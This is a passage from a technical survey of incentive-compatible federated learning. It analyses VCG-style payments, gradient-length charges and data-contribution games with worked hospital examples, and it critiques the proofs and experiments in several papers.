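The first part is $2A/n_k$, twice the bound on an agent's excess risk when it trains alone. The factor of two comes from how the proof separates sampling error from optimisation error. The optimisation term shrinks with every training round and is at most $L_g^2\theta^2/\mu K$ if training brings $w^*$ to within $\theta/K$ of the optimum, as the theorem requires.

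The slack therefore falls as each agent collects more records, but not as more agents join. In the readmission example, where $A=1.33$, the slack is about 0.027 for hospitals with 100 records each, whether there are 10 hospitals or 1,000. By contrast, the incentive bound that Chakarov and colleagues prove for a different payment rule has the number of agents in its denominator.

If agents have different numbers of records, the average of $1/n_j$ over all agents replaces $1/n_k$, and small datasets dominate this average. If nine hospitals have 1,000 records each and a tenth has ten, the slack for every hospital is the same as if each had about 92 records.

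The formula does not include the distance between local distributions, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is robust to non-i.i.d. data. Differences between agents can still affect the formula's value indirectly, since a shared model that fits some patients badly may have a larger $L_\ell$.

### Can such a guarantee deter manipulation?

A slack of this size could exceed the gain from misreporting that FFL is meant to remove. Suppose the earlier federation, with 10,000 records and $A=100$, consists of ten hospitals with 1,000 records each. Without payments, a hospital at a distance of 0.10 from the others could lower its risk bound by about 0.09 by exaggerating. The slack is 0.20, so the theorem does not rule out a gain of about 0.09 under FFL.

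The guarantee is even weaker for larger models. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues train a logistic regression with about 7,850 parameters on images of handwritten digits. With $L_\ell=\mu=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and 1,000 images per agent, the slack would be about 50, far more than any loss the agents could avoid.

But this is an upper bound, and the real incentive to deviate can be much smaller. A hospital that minimises the loss on its own records, $F_k$, plus its payment knows $F_k$ exactly, so the ordinary VCG argument applies. Its gain from deviating is at most $2\epsilon+K[F(w^*)-F(w^o)]$, which contains no sampling error and is close to $2\epsilon$ after enough training.

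The sampling term arises only when the outcome is judged on future patients, and the bound is loose even then. The proof multiplies the sampling error of the entire federation by $K$. In the readmission example, with ten hospitals of 100 records each, the average regret from honest reporting under exact VCG payments was 0.00016, about 1/170 of the bound of 0.027.

FFL can therefore discourage manipulation even where its formal guarantee is too weak to prove it. As before, the exception is a hospital whose side information gives it a reason to adjust its gradients.

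### Whether agents want to join

An agent compares its loss plus payment inside FFL with its loss when it trains alone. Suppose for the moment that payments reflected expected risks. Multiplying both sides of the comparison by $p_k$ shows that agent $k$ is at least as well off inside if

$$\sum_jp_jE_j(w^o)\le p_kE_k(w_k^L)+\min_w\sum_{j\neq k}p_jE_j(w).$$

The federation as a whole must do at least as well with one shared model as it would if agent $k$ trained alone and the other agents shared a separate model.

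Agents cannot check this condition, so Zhang and colleagues work with upper bounds. They assume that a single federation has a lower risk bound than any division of the agents into clusters that train separately. Under this assumption, they show that an agent's risk bound inside FFL exceeds its bound for training alone by at most $\epsilon+K\Phi(\delta)$. Since $K\Phi$ is again about $2A/n_k$, "voluntary participation" here allows a considerable loss. The result also matters only to agents who decide by comparing upper bounds, and such comparisons can mislead them.

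They suggest that the clustering assumption can hold when there are far more agents than records per agent, but it fails in large federations that contain distinct types of agent. Suppose half of the hospitals share one distribution, the other half share another, and the two distributions are a distance $D$ apart. With $n$ records in total, the average bound is $A/n+D$ for a single federation and $2A/n$ for two separate ones. The assumption therefore requires $D\le A/n$, if we ignore a logarithmic factor. With $A=100$ and $D=0.10$, it fails once the hospitals have more than 1,000 records between them. Adding more hospitals of the same two types makes the assumption harder to satisfy.

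The payments also give no one a reason to join, because they always go from the agent to the server. A hospital that would leave an honest federation without payments therefore has even more reason to leave FFL. The table shows the size of this effect when all hospitals have the same number of records and the same variance, and all but one have the same true mean. It gives the largest gap between the unusual hospital's true mean and the others' at which joining lowers that hospital's expected total. The gap is measured in standard errors of the hospital's own sample mean, and the payments are exact VCG payments.

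| Hospitals in the federation | Largest gap without payments | Largest gap with payments |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.99 |

With two hospitals, the payment takes the whole benefit of pooling data even if their patients are alike, but it makes little difference when there are many hospitals.

Weak budget balance is the only property that FFL satisfies exactly. Every retraining round adds a squared length to an agent's payment, so no payment is negative. The resulting surplus persists in large federations, because each agent pays less but more agents pay. With equal weights and squared loss, exact VCG payments add up to the sample variance of the agents' means. In the three-hospital example, the payments are 0.5, 0.5 and 2, for a total of 3.

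### Retraining without groups of agents

Zhang and colleagues also design a differentially private version, DP-FFL, which adds noise to the gradients so that outsiders cannot infer individual records. With noisy gradients, the number of retraining rounds per agent no longer falls as $K$ grows. They therefore reduce the number of retraining runs by dividing the agents at random into $L$ groups of roughly equal size and retraining once without each group. If $w_l^o$ is the best model without group $l$, an agent $k$ in that group pays

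$$\pi_k=\frac1{p_k}\sum_{j\neq k}p_j\big[F_j(w^o)-F_j(w_l^o)\big].$$

With exact optimisation, honesty remains optimal however coarse the groups are, because agent $k$ cannot influence $w_l^o$. But grouping can leave the server with a deficit. If hospitals 2 and 3 form a group in the three-hospital example, the best model without them is $w=0$. Hospital 2's payment becomes −4, so the server pays it 4. Hospitals 1 and 3 pay only 0.5 and 2, which leaves the server 1.5 short.

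To keep each payment within $\epsilon$ of the VCG payment, it is enough to have

$$L\ge\min\left\{K,\ \frac{L_f}{\mu}\sqrt{\frac{L_g(K-1)}{2\epsilon}}\right\}$$

groups. If all the constants are 1 and $\epsilon=0.01$, that is 224 groups for 1,000 agents. But in this case the exact payments are at most 0.0005, so charging honest agents nothing would be more accurate than the theorem requires. The same is true in general. The formula gives fewer groups than agents only when $K$ is above roughly $L_gL_f^2/2\mu^2\epsilon$, and by then honest agents' VCG payments are already at or below about $\epsilon$. The theorem therefore does not show that grouping gives accurate payments where payments are large enough to matter.

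### The price of privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one record can affect what an algorithm publishes. An algorithm is $(\alpha,\beta)$-differentially private if changing one record multiplies the probability of any output by at most $e^\alpha$, apart from a small allowance $\beta$. With $\alpha=0.1$, a probability can rise by about 10.5%. A smaller $\alpha$ means stronger privacy.

In DP-FFL, agents add up their gradients cryptographically, so the server sees only the sum, to which it adds a single random noise term. After each retraining run, every agent reports how much its loss differs between $w^*$ and the retrained model. The server computes each agent's payment from the other agents' reports and adds noise to the payment as well.

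Zhang and colleagues describe a trade-off between privacy, the number of rounds and the accuracy of payments:

- Stronger privacy requires more noise. The noise part of their bound on payment error grows roughly like $1/\alpha^2$, so halving $\alpha$ makes it about four times as large.
- With more noise, it pays to stop earlier, since further rounds add more noise than they remove error. Strong privacy therefore goes with few rounds and inaccurate payments.
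- Smaller steps in the retraining phase require more rounds but barely change the error bound.
- Perfect accuracy would require no privacy, unlimited rounds and a separate retraining run for every agent.

This bound concerns the expected payment, so it leaves out the noise that the server adds to each payment at the end. That noise has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{4\sqrt{K\log(1/\beta)}}{n_{\min}\alpha},$$

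where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest dataset. With ten agents, 1,000 records each, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.01$, it is 0.27, on a scale where losses run from 0 to 1. With 1,000 such agents it is 2.7, although their VCG payments would be tiny. Agents who care only about averages would not mind, since the noise is zero on average. A hospital with a fixed budget probably would.

### Experiments with handwritten digits

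Zhang and colleagues tested both mechanisms with ten agents on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. They first assigned all images of a digit to one agent, then moved each image to a random agent with probability $1-q$, so a higher $q$ makes the agents' data differ more. They used 80 training rounds and 20 retraining rounds.

With $q=0.05$ and between 10,000 and 40,000 images, both mechanisms had lower loss and higher test accuracy than local training. They also did much better than FedAvg when one agent amplified its gradients. Agents' total costs, including payments, were lower than the loss from training alone.

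When the agents' data differed more, FFL and DP-FFL did not always leave them better off than local training. With 10,000 images, they did so only up to $q=0.15$, where about 24% of an agent's images show its own digit, compared with 10% if the data are evenly mixed. Beyond that level, agents would rather leave, even though the difference is not extreme. Weaker privacy reduced both the average payment error and its spread. Four groups were enough to keep the error fairly small.

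These experiments show that manipulation can do serious damage and that payments need not cancel the benefits of joining. They do not test whether FFL deters manipulation, because no agent tries to manipulate training under it. Zhang and colleagues do not report how strongly the manipulating agent amplified its gradients, so some of the damage may have come from steps so large that training became unstable, rather than from favouring one agent's data.

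### Where the mechanism could fail

The theory does not cover neural networks. Retraining one without agent $k$ could lead to a better model simply because it continues the search, and the server would then charge agent $k$ for an improvement that its absence did not cause.

The retraining phase is also vulnerable because the gradients an agent sends there affect only other agents' payments. If computing them has any cost, the agent does better to send zeros. In the experiments with FFL, each agent had to compute 180 gradients for the other nine agents' payments, compared with about 80 for training. Zhang and colleagues name these costs as a subject for future work. Procaccia and colleagues reimburse agents for the samples they contribute, but paying agents for retraining would not be enough unless the server could verify the work.

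Collusion makes the problem worse. If all hospitals agree to send zeros during retraining, the stopping rule ends it immediately and nobody pays anything, so they are free to exaggerate during training. The server could compare the first retraining gradients with those from the end of training, but the mechanism doesn't do this. Chen and Wang point out a similar weakness in another gradient-based version of VCG, where agents report the loss values used for payments and could manipulate them separately from the training.

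*Efficient Core-selecting Incentive Mechanism for Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (2023) addresses groups that might break away, rather than groups that lie. It replaces VCG payments with payments under which no group could do much better by leaving. An agent can then gain by misreporting, but its gain is at most the difference between its VCG payment and its actual payment, plus a small tolerance.

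Agents must also trust the server, which keeps the payments and chooses the step size. In the three-hospital example, raising the step size from $1/6$ to $1/2$ increases hospital 3's payment from 2.25 to 3. The hospital cannot easily detect such a change because it takes no part in the retraining that determines what it owes.

Later work uses parts of this design. *A Smart Contract based Crowdfunding Mechanism for Hierarchical Federated Learning* (2022) notes that hierarchical federated learning already sorts devices into clusters, which could make it well suited to group-based VCG payments. Chen and Wang drop both the server and the VCG payment. In their scheme, neighbouring agents watch each other's models during training, and the one whose model changes direction more sharply pays the other.

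## Truthfulness in expectation: charging agents for large gradients

FFL has to retrain the model to calculate what each agent owes, and the agents have no reason to do this extra work honestly. Chakarov and colleagues avoid retraining by calculating payments from the gradients that agents already send during training. In each round, agents with larger gradients than the others pay, and agents with smaller ones receive the money.

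### The payment rule

In round $t$, agent $k$ draws a fresh record from its local distribution and computes the gradient $g_{k,t}$ at the current model. It then sends

$$m_{k,t}=\gamma\,g_{k,t}+b\,\xi.$$

The agent chooses the multiplier $\gamma$, which must have a size of at least 1, and the noise level $b\ge0$. The noise $\xi$ is independent of everything else and has a mean of zero and an average squared length of 1. An honest agent uses $\gamma=1$ and $b=0$. The server averages the $K$ messages, takes a step of size $\eta_t$, and charges agent $k$

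$$\pi_{k,t}=C_t\left(\lVert m_{k,t}\rVert^2-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne k}\lVert m_{j,t}\rVert^2\right).$$

As before, a negative payment goes from the server to the agent. The price $C_t$ is the same for everyone. Each agent's squared length enters its own payment with weight $1$ and each of the other $K-1$ payments with weight $-1/(K-1)$. The payments therefore always sum to zero, so the server has no surplus to keep, unlike in FFL.

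The rule deters exaggeration because the charge grows faster than the benefit. Suppose an agent's reward changes by at most $L_R$ when the final model moves by one unit. In the last round of training:

1. Lengthening the gradient by $u$ moves the model by $\eta_t u/K$, which is worth at most $L_R\eta_t u/K$ to the agent.
2. The squared length rises from $\lVert g\rVert^2$ to $(\lVert g\rVert+u)^2$, so the charge rises by $C_t(2\lVert g\rVert u+u^2)$.
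3. The benefit is proportional to $u$, while the charge contains $u^2$, so a large exaggeration always costs more than it gains. If $2C_t\lVert g\rVert$ is at least $L_R\eta_t/K$, even a small one does.

Adding noise raises the expected charge by $C_tb^2$.

### One round with three hospitals

Suppose three hospitals have the gradients (2, 1), (1, −1) and (0, 1), with squared lengths of 5, 2 and 1. The price is 0.1, the step size is 0.3 and $L_R=2$, so each extra unit of gradient length moves the model by 0.1 and is worth at most 0.2. The table shows what happens if hospital 3 exaggerates its gradient.

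| Hospital 3 sends | Hospital 1 pays | Hospital 2 pays | Hospital 3 pays | Rise in hospital 3's charge | Most it can gain from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), honest | 0.35 | −0.10 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 2) | 0.20 | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| (0, 3) | −0.05 | −0.50 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

An agent does not gain by exaggerating its gradient, but it can gain by sending nothing. If hospital 1 sends zeros while the others are honest, it receives 0.15 instead of paying 0.35, which saves it 0.50. The model moves by 0.22, and the hospital loses at most 0.45 from that change. Chakarov and colleagues exclude this move by requiring $\gamma$ to have a size of at least 1. Chen and Wang restrict their scheme similarly, arguing that an agent gains nothing by reducing its influence. That is true without payments, but a charge on gradient length gives agents a reason to send less.

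The definition also allows $\gamma=-1$, which reverses the gradient without changing its length or the charge. A hospital that wants a good model would not do this, but a competitor might. The proof covers only multipliers of 1 or more.

### Two meanings of "approximately truthful"

Chakarov and colleagues want their mechanism to satisfy two conditions, both assuming that the other agents are honest. The mechanism is $\varepsilon$-Bayesian incentive compatible if no allowed strategy raises an agent's expected utility by more than $\varepsilon$ compared with honesty. It produces $\varepsilon$-approximately truthful reporting if, under the agent's best strategy, the average squared distance between $\gamma g$ and $g$ is at most $\varepsilon^2$ and the noise level is at most $\varepsilon$.

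Neither condition implies the other, because one limits what an agent can gain and the other limits how far it departs from the truth. Suppose an agent gains $ru-Cu^2$ by lengthening its gradient by $u$. Its best choice is $u=r/2C$, which gains it $r^2/4C$.

| $r$ | $C$ | Best exaggeration $u$ | Gain over honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00001 | 50 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 0.01 | 5 |

An agent in the first row gains little from its best message, which is far from the truth, while an agent in the second row gains 200 times as much from a message close to the truth.

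The main theorem sets the price at

$$C_t=\frac{\sqrt2\,\eta_tL_RD_t}{K\varepsilon},$$

where $D_t$ limits how much a shift in the model in round $t$ can grow by the end of training. Every agent's best strategy is then $\varepsilon$-approximately truthful, and its incentive slack over the whole of training is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt2\,L_R\,\varepsilon}{K}\sum_t\eta_tD_t.$$

The proof drops the term $2\lVert g\rVert u$ from the charge. Keeping it gives a stronger result in most rounds, namely that an agent never gains by amplifying if its root-mean-square gradient length is at least $\varepsilon/2$. Sampling noise can keep gradients above this level even when the model is nearly optimal. But the same term also gives agents a reason to shrink their gradients. At the theorem's price, an agent whose root-mean-square gradient length exceeds $\varepsilon$ does better in that round by sending zeros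 than by reporting honestly.

### What an agent needs to know

The expectation is over the records that agents draw in each round and any noise they add, not over possible local distributions. Nobody needs a prior, despite the word "Bayesian", and the result holds for any local distributions that meet the assumptions about the losses. The guarantee has no failure probability, unlike FFL's, although an honest agent can still be unlucky in a particular run.

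As in the readmission example, an agent that draws fresh records can send gradients that are correct on average without knowing its distribution. But a real hospital may have to reuse the same 100 records for thousands of rounds, so its gradients lead towards the minimum of its empirical risk instead of its expected risk. The limit on what it can gain by amplifying its gradients still applies, even if it cares about future patients, because the proof requires only that the reward change smoothly with the model. However, the errors in the records carry over to the shared model.

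An agent's multiplier must not depend on the record it has just drawn, so the theorem does not cover a hospital that recognises an unusual patient and gives that patient's gradient less weight.

### Does the guarantee survive many rounds?

Chen and Wang object that the incentive slack grows without limit as training continues. The formula for $D_t$ supports them. With $\mu$ and $L_g$ as the least and greatest curvature of the loss, $D_t^2$ is the product, over all later rounds $l$, of

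$$2\,(1-2\eta_l\mu+\eta_l^2L_g^2).$$

When the steps are small, each factor is close to 2, so $D_t$ is about $2^{50}$, or $10^{15}$, for a deviation 100 rounds before the end. This makes both the price and the slack absurdly large.

The factor of 2 is avoidable, though. It comes from an inequality that separates the effect of a new deviation from the effects of earlier ones. The proof changes one round at a time and treats the agent as honest afterwards, so later rounds contain no new deviation and the inequality is unnecessary there. Without the 2, the sum of $\eta_tD_t$ is about $1/\mu$ for small steps, and the slack stays near $\sqrt2L_R\varepsilon/K\mu$ however long training lasts.

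The proof has another gap that is harder to close. It counts a deviation's effect on the payment in the same round but not on later payments. An agent that pulls the model towards its own data will have shorter gradients afterwards, while the other agents' gradients will be longer on average, so the agent's later charges fall. With squared losses of equal curvature and no sampling noise, this reduction offsets $1/(K-1)$ of the extra charge for a small, sustained exaggeration once training has settled. That is half the extra charge with three agents but only about 1% with 100.

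### Convergence and the size of payments

Let $\bar E$ be the average of the agents' expected risks and $w^*$ the model that minimises it. Chakarov and colleagues measure differences between agents with two numbers:

- $\zeta^2$ limits how far the squared length of any agent's expected gradient can lie from that of the average gradient.
- $\rho^2$ limits how much the variance of the sampled gradients can differ between two agents.

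If no agent's gradient variance exceeds $M+M_V\lVert\nabla E_k\rVert^2$ and all agents are $\varepsilon$-approximately truthful, then after $T$ rounds with suitably shrinking steps,

$$\mathbb E[\bar E(w_T)]-\bar E(w^*)\le\max\left\{\frac{16L_g(2\varepsilon^2+M+M_V\zeta^2)}{3K\mu^2(s+T)},\ \frac{(s+1)\,(\bar E(w_1)-\bar E(w^*))}{s+T}\right\},$$

where $s=4L_g(2M_V+K)/\mu K$. The error falls like $1/T$. The left-hand expression in the maximum is the effect of noise, which shrinks as more agents join because the server averages more samples. The right-hand expression is what remains of the error in the starting model. An alternative bound in the appendix shows this part fading faster, like $1/T^2$.

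The proof treats the average message as an unbiased gradient, which is correct for honest agents but not for agents who exaggerate a little in every round. Such agents could leave the final model's loss up to $\varepsilon^2/2\mu$ above the minimum, no matter how long training continues.

For honest agents, the expected total payment is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt2\,L_R\,(2\zeta^2+\rho^2)}{K\varepsilon}\sum_t\eta_tD_t.$$

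The printed theorem, which also allows for small exaggerations, omits the division by $\varepsilon$ that appears in the price. It therefore doesn't show that halving $\varepsilon$ to get more truthful reports also doubles the bound on what honest agents pay. Chen and Wang describe the same trade-off for their own payments and warn that it could make participation too expensive for some agents.

The bound shrinks like $1/K$ if $\zeta$ and $\rho$ stay fixed as agents join, and still shrinks like $1/\sqrt K$ if both grow like $K^{1/4}$. But for squared losses with different minima, no finite $\zeta$ works for every model, so the bound is meaningful only for the range of models reached during training.

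### Do honest atypical agents pay more?

Payments usually continue even at the best shared model. The expected gradients sum to zero there, but each agent's own gradient is zero only if the model is also best for that agent. In the earlier example with four quadratic losses, the squared gradient lengths at the shared optimum are 6.25, 0.25, 20.25 and 2.25. Agent 3 therefore pays $17.33C_t$ in every round, and agents 1, 2 and 4 receive $1.33C_t$, $9.33C_t$ and $6.67C_t$, respectively.

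The rule charges agents for large gradients, which is not quite the same as charging them for being atypical. Agent 1's preferred model is further from the shared one than agent 3's, yet agent 1 receives money because its loss rises less steeply. Noisy gradients also raise an agent's charge, so a hospital could pay less by averaging each gradient over more records, which would help the federation too.

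With a constant price, these transfers between honest agents continue throughout training. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier scheme that deters firms from adding noise to sabotage their rivals' models. Its expected payments cancel when everyone is honest, so these transfers do not arise. But the firms in that setting all want to minimise the same loss, so honest firms agree on what the final model should be.

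Chen and Wang instead reduce the transfers by making payments for sharp changes of direction shrink with the step size, so an honest agent's expected payment per round tends to zero. They also prove that the total gain from manipulation stays finite over infinitely many rounds and that the model converges to the exact optimum. They acknowledge that an agent could still collect money by consistently sending very small gradients, but they treat this as sabotage and leave it for future work.

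### Experiments with three agents

Chakarov and colleagues tested their rule on neural networks, which the theory does not cover. They used three tasks: recognising handwritten characters from FEMNIST, judging the sentiment of Twitter posts, and predicting the next character in Shakespeare's plays. For each task they combined users' data (from 3,597 users for FEMNIST, 2,153 for Twitter and 800 for Shakespeare) into three agents of equal size. One agent multiplied all its gradients by a fixed number between 1 and 3, and the other two were honest. Training took 10,650 rounds on FEMNIST and 3,550 on the other tasks. An agent's utility was the negative of the sum of its test loss and its payments, averaged over ten runs.

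Without payments, exaggeration raised the manipulating agent's utility on FEMNIST and Shakespeare, but only marginally on Twitter. With a high enough price, its utility fell as the multiplier rose. The FEMNIST runs used constant prices, ranging from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$, instead of the theorem's formula. Further runs varied the noise level from 0 to 3.

The rule also worked when the server took the median of the agents' values for each parameter instead of the mean, and when it used FedAvg. The median already limits one agent's influence, so agents had less to gain from exaggerating. With FedAvg on Shakespeare, the measured utilities were all within about 0.02 of each other, so that test provides little evidence of deterrence. The right price also varied widely. On Twitter, the highest price tested was $10^{-5}$ with ordinary averaging and $2\times10^{-3}$ with the median. A server would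 have to find a suitable price by trial and error, without observing agents' utilities directly as the experimenters did.

No agent in these experiments shrank or reversed its gradients, and no two agents manipulated at once. Combining hundreds of users into each agent probably also made the agents more alike than individual users or hospitals would be. Chen and Wang tested their own rule somewhat further, by having two of their five agents manipulate together. In some runs, the two chose the multiplier and noise level that gave them the highest utility. A high price again made honesty the best choice.

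### UPBReD: reporting gradients and amounts of data

Doshi, Kesari and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivize Contribution and Learn Parameters Too*, also treat gradients as strategic reports, but they let agents choose how much costly data to use. In their basic algorithm, UPBReD (Updated Parameter Best Response Dynamics), each agent adjusts its amount of data every round in the direction that raises its own utility, then sends the server this amount and a gradient. Doshi and colleagues prove that, if agents report honestly and the utilities meet certain curvature conditions, the process converges to a Nash equilibrium. Agents may contribute only part of their data in that equilibrium.

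These agents know much more than the ones in Chakarov and colleagues' model. Each knows its cost, can calculate how much it values any model, and knows how that value would change if it used one more record. All the data come from one distribution, so the theory has no atypical agents.

A variant called T-UPBReD adds payments to make the reports truthful. After each update, agents report how much they value the new model, and the server pays each agent the sum of the values the others report, minus an amount the agent cannot influence. As under VCG, each agent then wants what is best for the group. An agent whose reported value differs from its true value also pays a penalty of at least $\Gamma$, a bound on how far one training step can fall short of the best possible model for that round.

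Doshi and colleagues claim that honesty is exactly optimal in every round if the others are honest. But their proof subtracts $\Gamma$ for every misreport, while the payment rule subtracts it only for a false value. An agent can therefore avoid the penalty by sending a false gradient and reporting its value truthfully. For example, suppose two agents each value model $w$ at $-(w-1)^2$, the current model is $w=0$ and the step size is 0.1. Honest gradients of 2 lead to $w=0.2$ and a total value of −1.28. If one agent reports 18 instead, the model moves to $w=1$ and the total value rises to 0, so the agent gains 1.28 by lying. This lie helps both agents, but it shows that the argument supports only the weaker claim that an agent can gain at most $\Gamma$ per round by lying. The server would also need to know the agent's true value to apply the penalty.

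The two-phase version, 2P-UPBReD, aims to make agents contribute all their data. If agent $k$ uses $s_k$ records, it receives

$$\beta\left(s_k-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne k}s_j\right)$$

from the server. This has the same balanced form as Chakarov and colleagues' rule, but it rewards large contributions instead of charging for large gradients. If $\beta$ is high enough to outweigh the cost of another record, every agent contributes everything, and ordinary training then finds the best model. In experiments on CIFAR-10, FEMNIST and Twitter, the agents' total value, before costs and payments, matched that of FedAvg with full participation. Doshi and colleagues did not test T-UPBReD.

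The payments can be harsh on agents with little data. In one FEMNIST experiment with ten agents and $\beta=2$, average contributions ranged from 251 to 393 images. By the formula, the smallest agent would pay about 219 and the largest would receive about 97, while an image cost an agent at most 1 to use. The smallest agent would pay this even though it contributed all its images. It could avoid the charge by claiming to have used about 110 more images, and 2P-UPBReD cannot detect this. Doshi and colleagues suggest adding the T-UPBReD payments to encourage honesty, but the payments would then no longer balance.

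## Asking agents to report their distributions and reimbursing their costs

Before training, the server can ask agents to describe their local distributions, calculate how many samples each should contribute, and pay for those samples. This determines how much data each agent supplies, which a charge on large gradients does not. In a 2026 paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations, Procaccia and colleagues argue that reimbursing agents' costs removes any reason to lie about their distributions. But an agent that can only estimate its distribution does best by overstating how much data it needs, at the server's expense.

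### The contribution game

In the game that Procaccia and colleagues study, agent $k$ draws $m_k$ cases from its local distribution and labels them at a cost of $c_k$ each. The server pools the labelled cases and selects a model from a given class of candidates, choosing one that fits all the pooled cases. One of the candidates is correct on every case, but nobody knows which. If several candidates fit the data, Procaccia and colleagues assume that the server picks the worst. Pooling the data would defeat the purpose of federated learning, so they treat it as a benchmark that real training approximates.

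Agent $k$ wants the model's error on its own distribution to be at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the samples, whichever candidate is correct. Learning theorists call such a model "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The agent's utility is

$$u_k(m)=a_k(m)-c_km_k,$$

where $m=(m_1,\dots,m_K)$ lists everyone's contributions, and $a_k(m)$ is 1 if they meet agent $k$'s target and 0 if they do not. Each agent can afford to reach its target alone, but would rather have others supply the data.

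### What happens without a server in charge

Suppose every case is of kind A or kind B. Alice's cases are A with probability $1-2\varepsilon$ and B with probability $2\varepsilon$, and Bob's probabilities are reversed. Any combination of labels is possible, so a model trained without a labelled case of kind B may get that kind wrong. Its error for Alice would then be $2\varepsilon$, which is too high. Both agents therefore need a labelled case of each kind.

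Let $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$. Alice and Bob can then label a total of either 2 cases or 149 in equilibrium. If each labels one case, the two cases are of different kinds with probability 0.961, which meets both targets. This is an equilibrium because neither can cut their contribution to zero without missing the targets. If Bob contributes nothing, Alice has to label 149 cases to be likely enough to see one of her rare B cases. This is also an equilibrium, because Alice's cases are enough for Bob to meet his targets and she would miss hers if she labelled fewer.

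Some games have no equilibrium in which every agent chooses a definite number of samples. Procaccia and colleagues construct one with three agents, each of whom needs at least a one-in-three chance of seeing one particular kind of case. A single sample from agent 2 gives agent 1 that chance, one from agent 3 gives it to agent 2, and one from agent 1 gives it to agent 3. Each agent therefore contributes only if the next one does not. If agent 1 contributes, agent 2 must not, so agent 3 must. But agent 3 has no reason to contribute, because agent 1's sample already meets its target. Assuming that agent 1 does not contribute leads to a similar contradiction. But an equilibrium in which agents randomise always exists.

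Even the lowest-cost equilibrium can be wasteful. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the price of stability, which is the cost of that equilibrium divided by the lowest cost that meets everyone's target, has no upper limit. In their example, Alice sees $n=1/2\varepsilon$ equally common kinds of case. Either all of them are negative or exactly one is positive, and Bob occasionally sees a case that reveals which is true. Bob doesn't need that case to meet his own target, so he contributes nothing, and Alice has to sample until she has seen all $n$ kinds.

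However, the ratio grows only with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$. With $\delta=0.05$, working alone in this example costs Alice more than cooperating only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.001, and twice as much only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.0000002.

The number of agents may matter more in practice. *One for One, or All for All* (Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2021) studied an earlier version of the game and found cases in which the best equilibrium among $K$ agents needs on the order of $\sqrt K$ times as many samples as the optimum. It also showed that an equilibrium exists if agents can vary their contributions continuously, an agent's own data always help it at some minimum rate, and the rate at which other agents' data help it is bounded. The paper also found that many agents would rather cut the contributions FedAvg relies on to between 1% and 25% of the original amount.

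### Finding a cheap plan

A server that knew every distribution and cost could tell each agent how many samples to supply. Procaccia and colleagues prove that just checking whether a given number of samples is enough is NP-hard, even with one agent, so no known algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every case.

The proof uses set cover, the problem of deciding whether some $m$ sets from a given list together contain every element. Each element becomes a wrong model, and each set becomes a case whose label rules out the models in that set. A sample of $m$ cases can then rule out every wrong model only if $m$ sets cover all the elements. But the argument works only if the agent accepts a tiny probability of success, so that one lucky sample is enough. At ordinary confidence levels, a server can check a plan by simulating many samples, though finding the cheapest plan for many agents could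 still be hard.

The server can find a reasonably cheap plan with a linear program, which minimises a linear cost subject to linear constraints. Let $q_k(h,h')$ be the probability that models $h$ and $h'$ disagree on one of agent $k$'s cases. If $h$ is correct, a sample rules out $h'$ as soon as it contains a case on which they disagree. The probability that it contains none is $\prod_k(1-q_k)^{m_k}$, and taking logarithms makes this linear in the contributions. With $H$ candidate models, the server solves

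$$\min_m\sum_kc_km_k\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_km_k\ln\frac{1}{1-q_k(h,h')}\ge\ln\frac H\delta$$

for every pair of models that disagree with probability above $\varepsilon$ for at least one agent. Each constraint keeps the chance of failing to rule out one bad model below $\delta/H$, so the chance of failing to rule out any of them stays below $\delta$.

The cheapest possible plan must keep the chance for each bad model below $\delta$. Multiplying that plan by

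$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)+\ln H}{\ln(1/\delta)}$$

satisfies every constraint in the program, so the program's solution costs at most this many times the optimum. With $\delta=0.05$, the factor is 1.46 for four models and 2.31 for 50.

The bound applies before the server rounds the numbers up to whole samples. In the Alice and Bob example, which has four possible labellings, the program assigns 1.11 samples to each agent. Rounding up gives each agent two, which is twice the optimum.

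When there are infinitely many models, the server solves the program for a finite set of representative models and multiplies the result by another factor. The guarantee then grows roughly with $d^2$, where $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how many labellings the class can produce. The number of representatives is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$ only if $d$ is fixed. With ten agents, $d=3$ and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.05$, the formula gives about $10^{21}$ representatives if its unspecified constants are one. For a neural network, the server would have to choose a short list of candidates in some other way.

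### Tests on handwriting and Shakespeare

The FEMNIST experiment described earlier, which showed that an agent's own data help it most, used the two writers with the most images, 1,047 in total. Procaccia and colleagues also tested two Shakespeare characters, Hamlet and Iago, who had 112,116 text samples. Training sets ranged from 10 to 450 images for FEMNIST and from 10,000 to 45,000 samples for Shakespeare. Larger training sets lowered both agents' losses.

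They tested the linear program only on FEMNIST. The candidate models were snapshots of a small image classifier, and they used unlabelled images to estimate how often each pair of models disagreed. With a cost of 1 per sample, they compared the program's total cost with the smallest total cost that a direct search could find. The program's total was 1.67 times the smallest one with five candidate models, 3.19 times with ten, and between 3.57 and 4.24 times with 15 to 50.

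With the longer lists of models, the program therefore ordered about four times as much data as the agents needed. Procaccia and colleagues describe the results as consistent with their theorem, but they do not report which $\delta$ they used. At $\delta=0.05$, the ratios for ten or more models would all exceed the theoretical limit. They would fall within it only if $\delta$ was at least about 0.4, or if the totals were so small that rounding affected the ratios. Neither experiment involved agents who could misreport.

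### Pay what you contribute

In practice, the server doesn't know the local distributions and has to ask. It knows the cost per sample, computes a plan from the reports, and can make agents carry it out. An agent can therefore influence its contribution only through what it reports. Under the pay-what-you-contribute rule, the server pays agent $k$

$$R_k=c_km_k+C_k,$$

where $C_k$ is a constant fixed in advance. The proof that honesty is optimal takes two lines:

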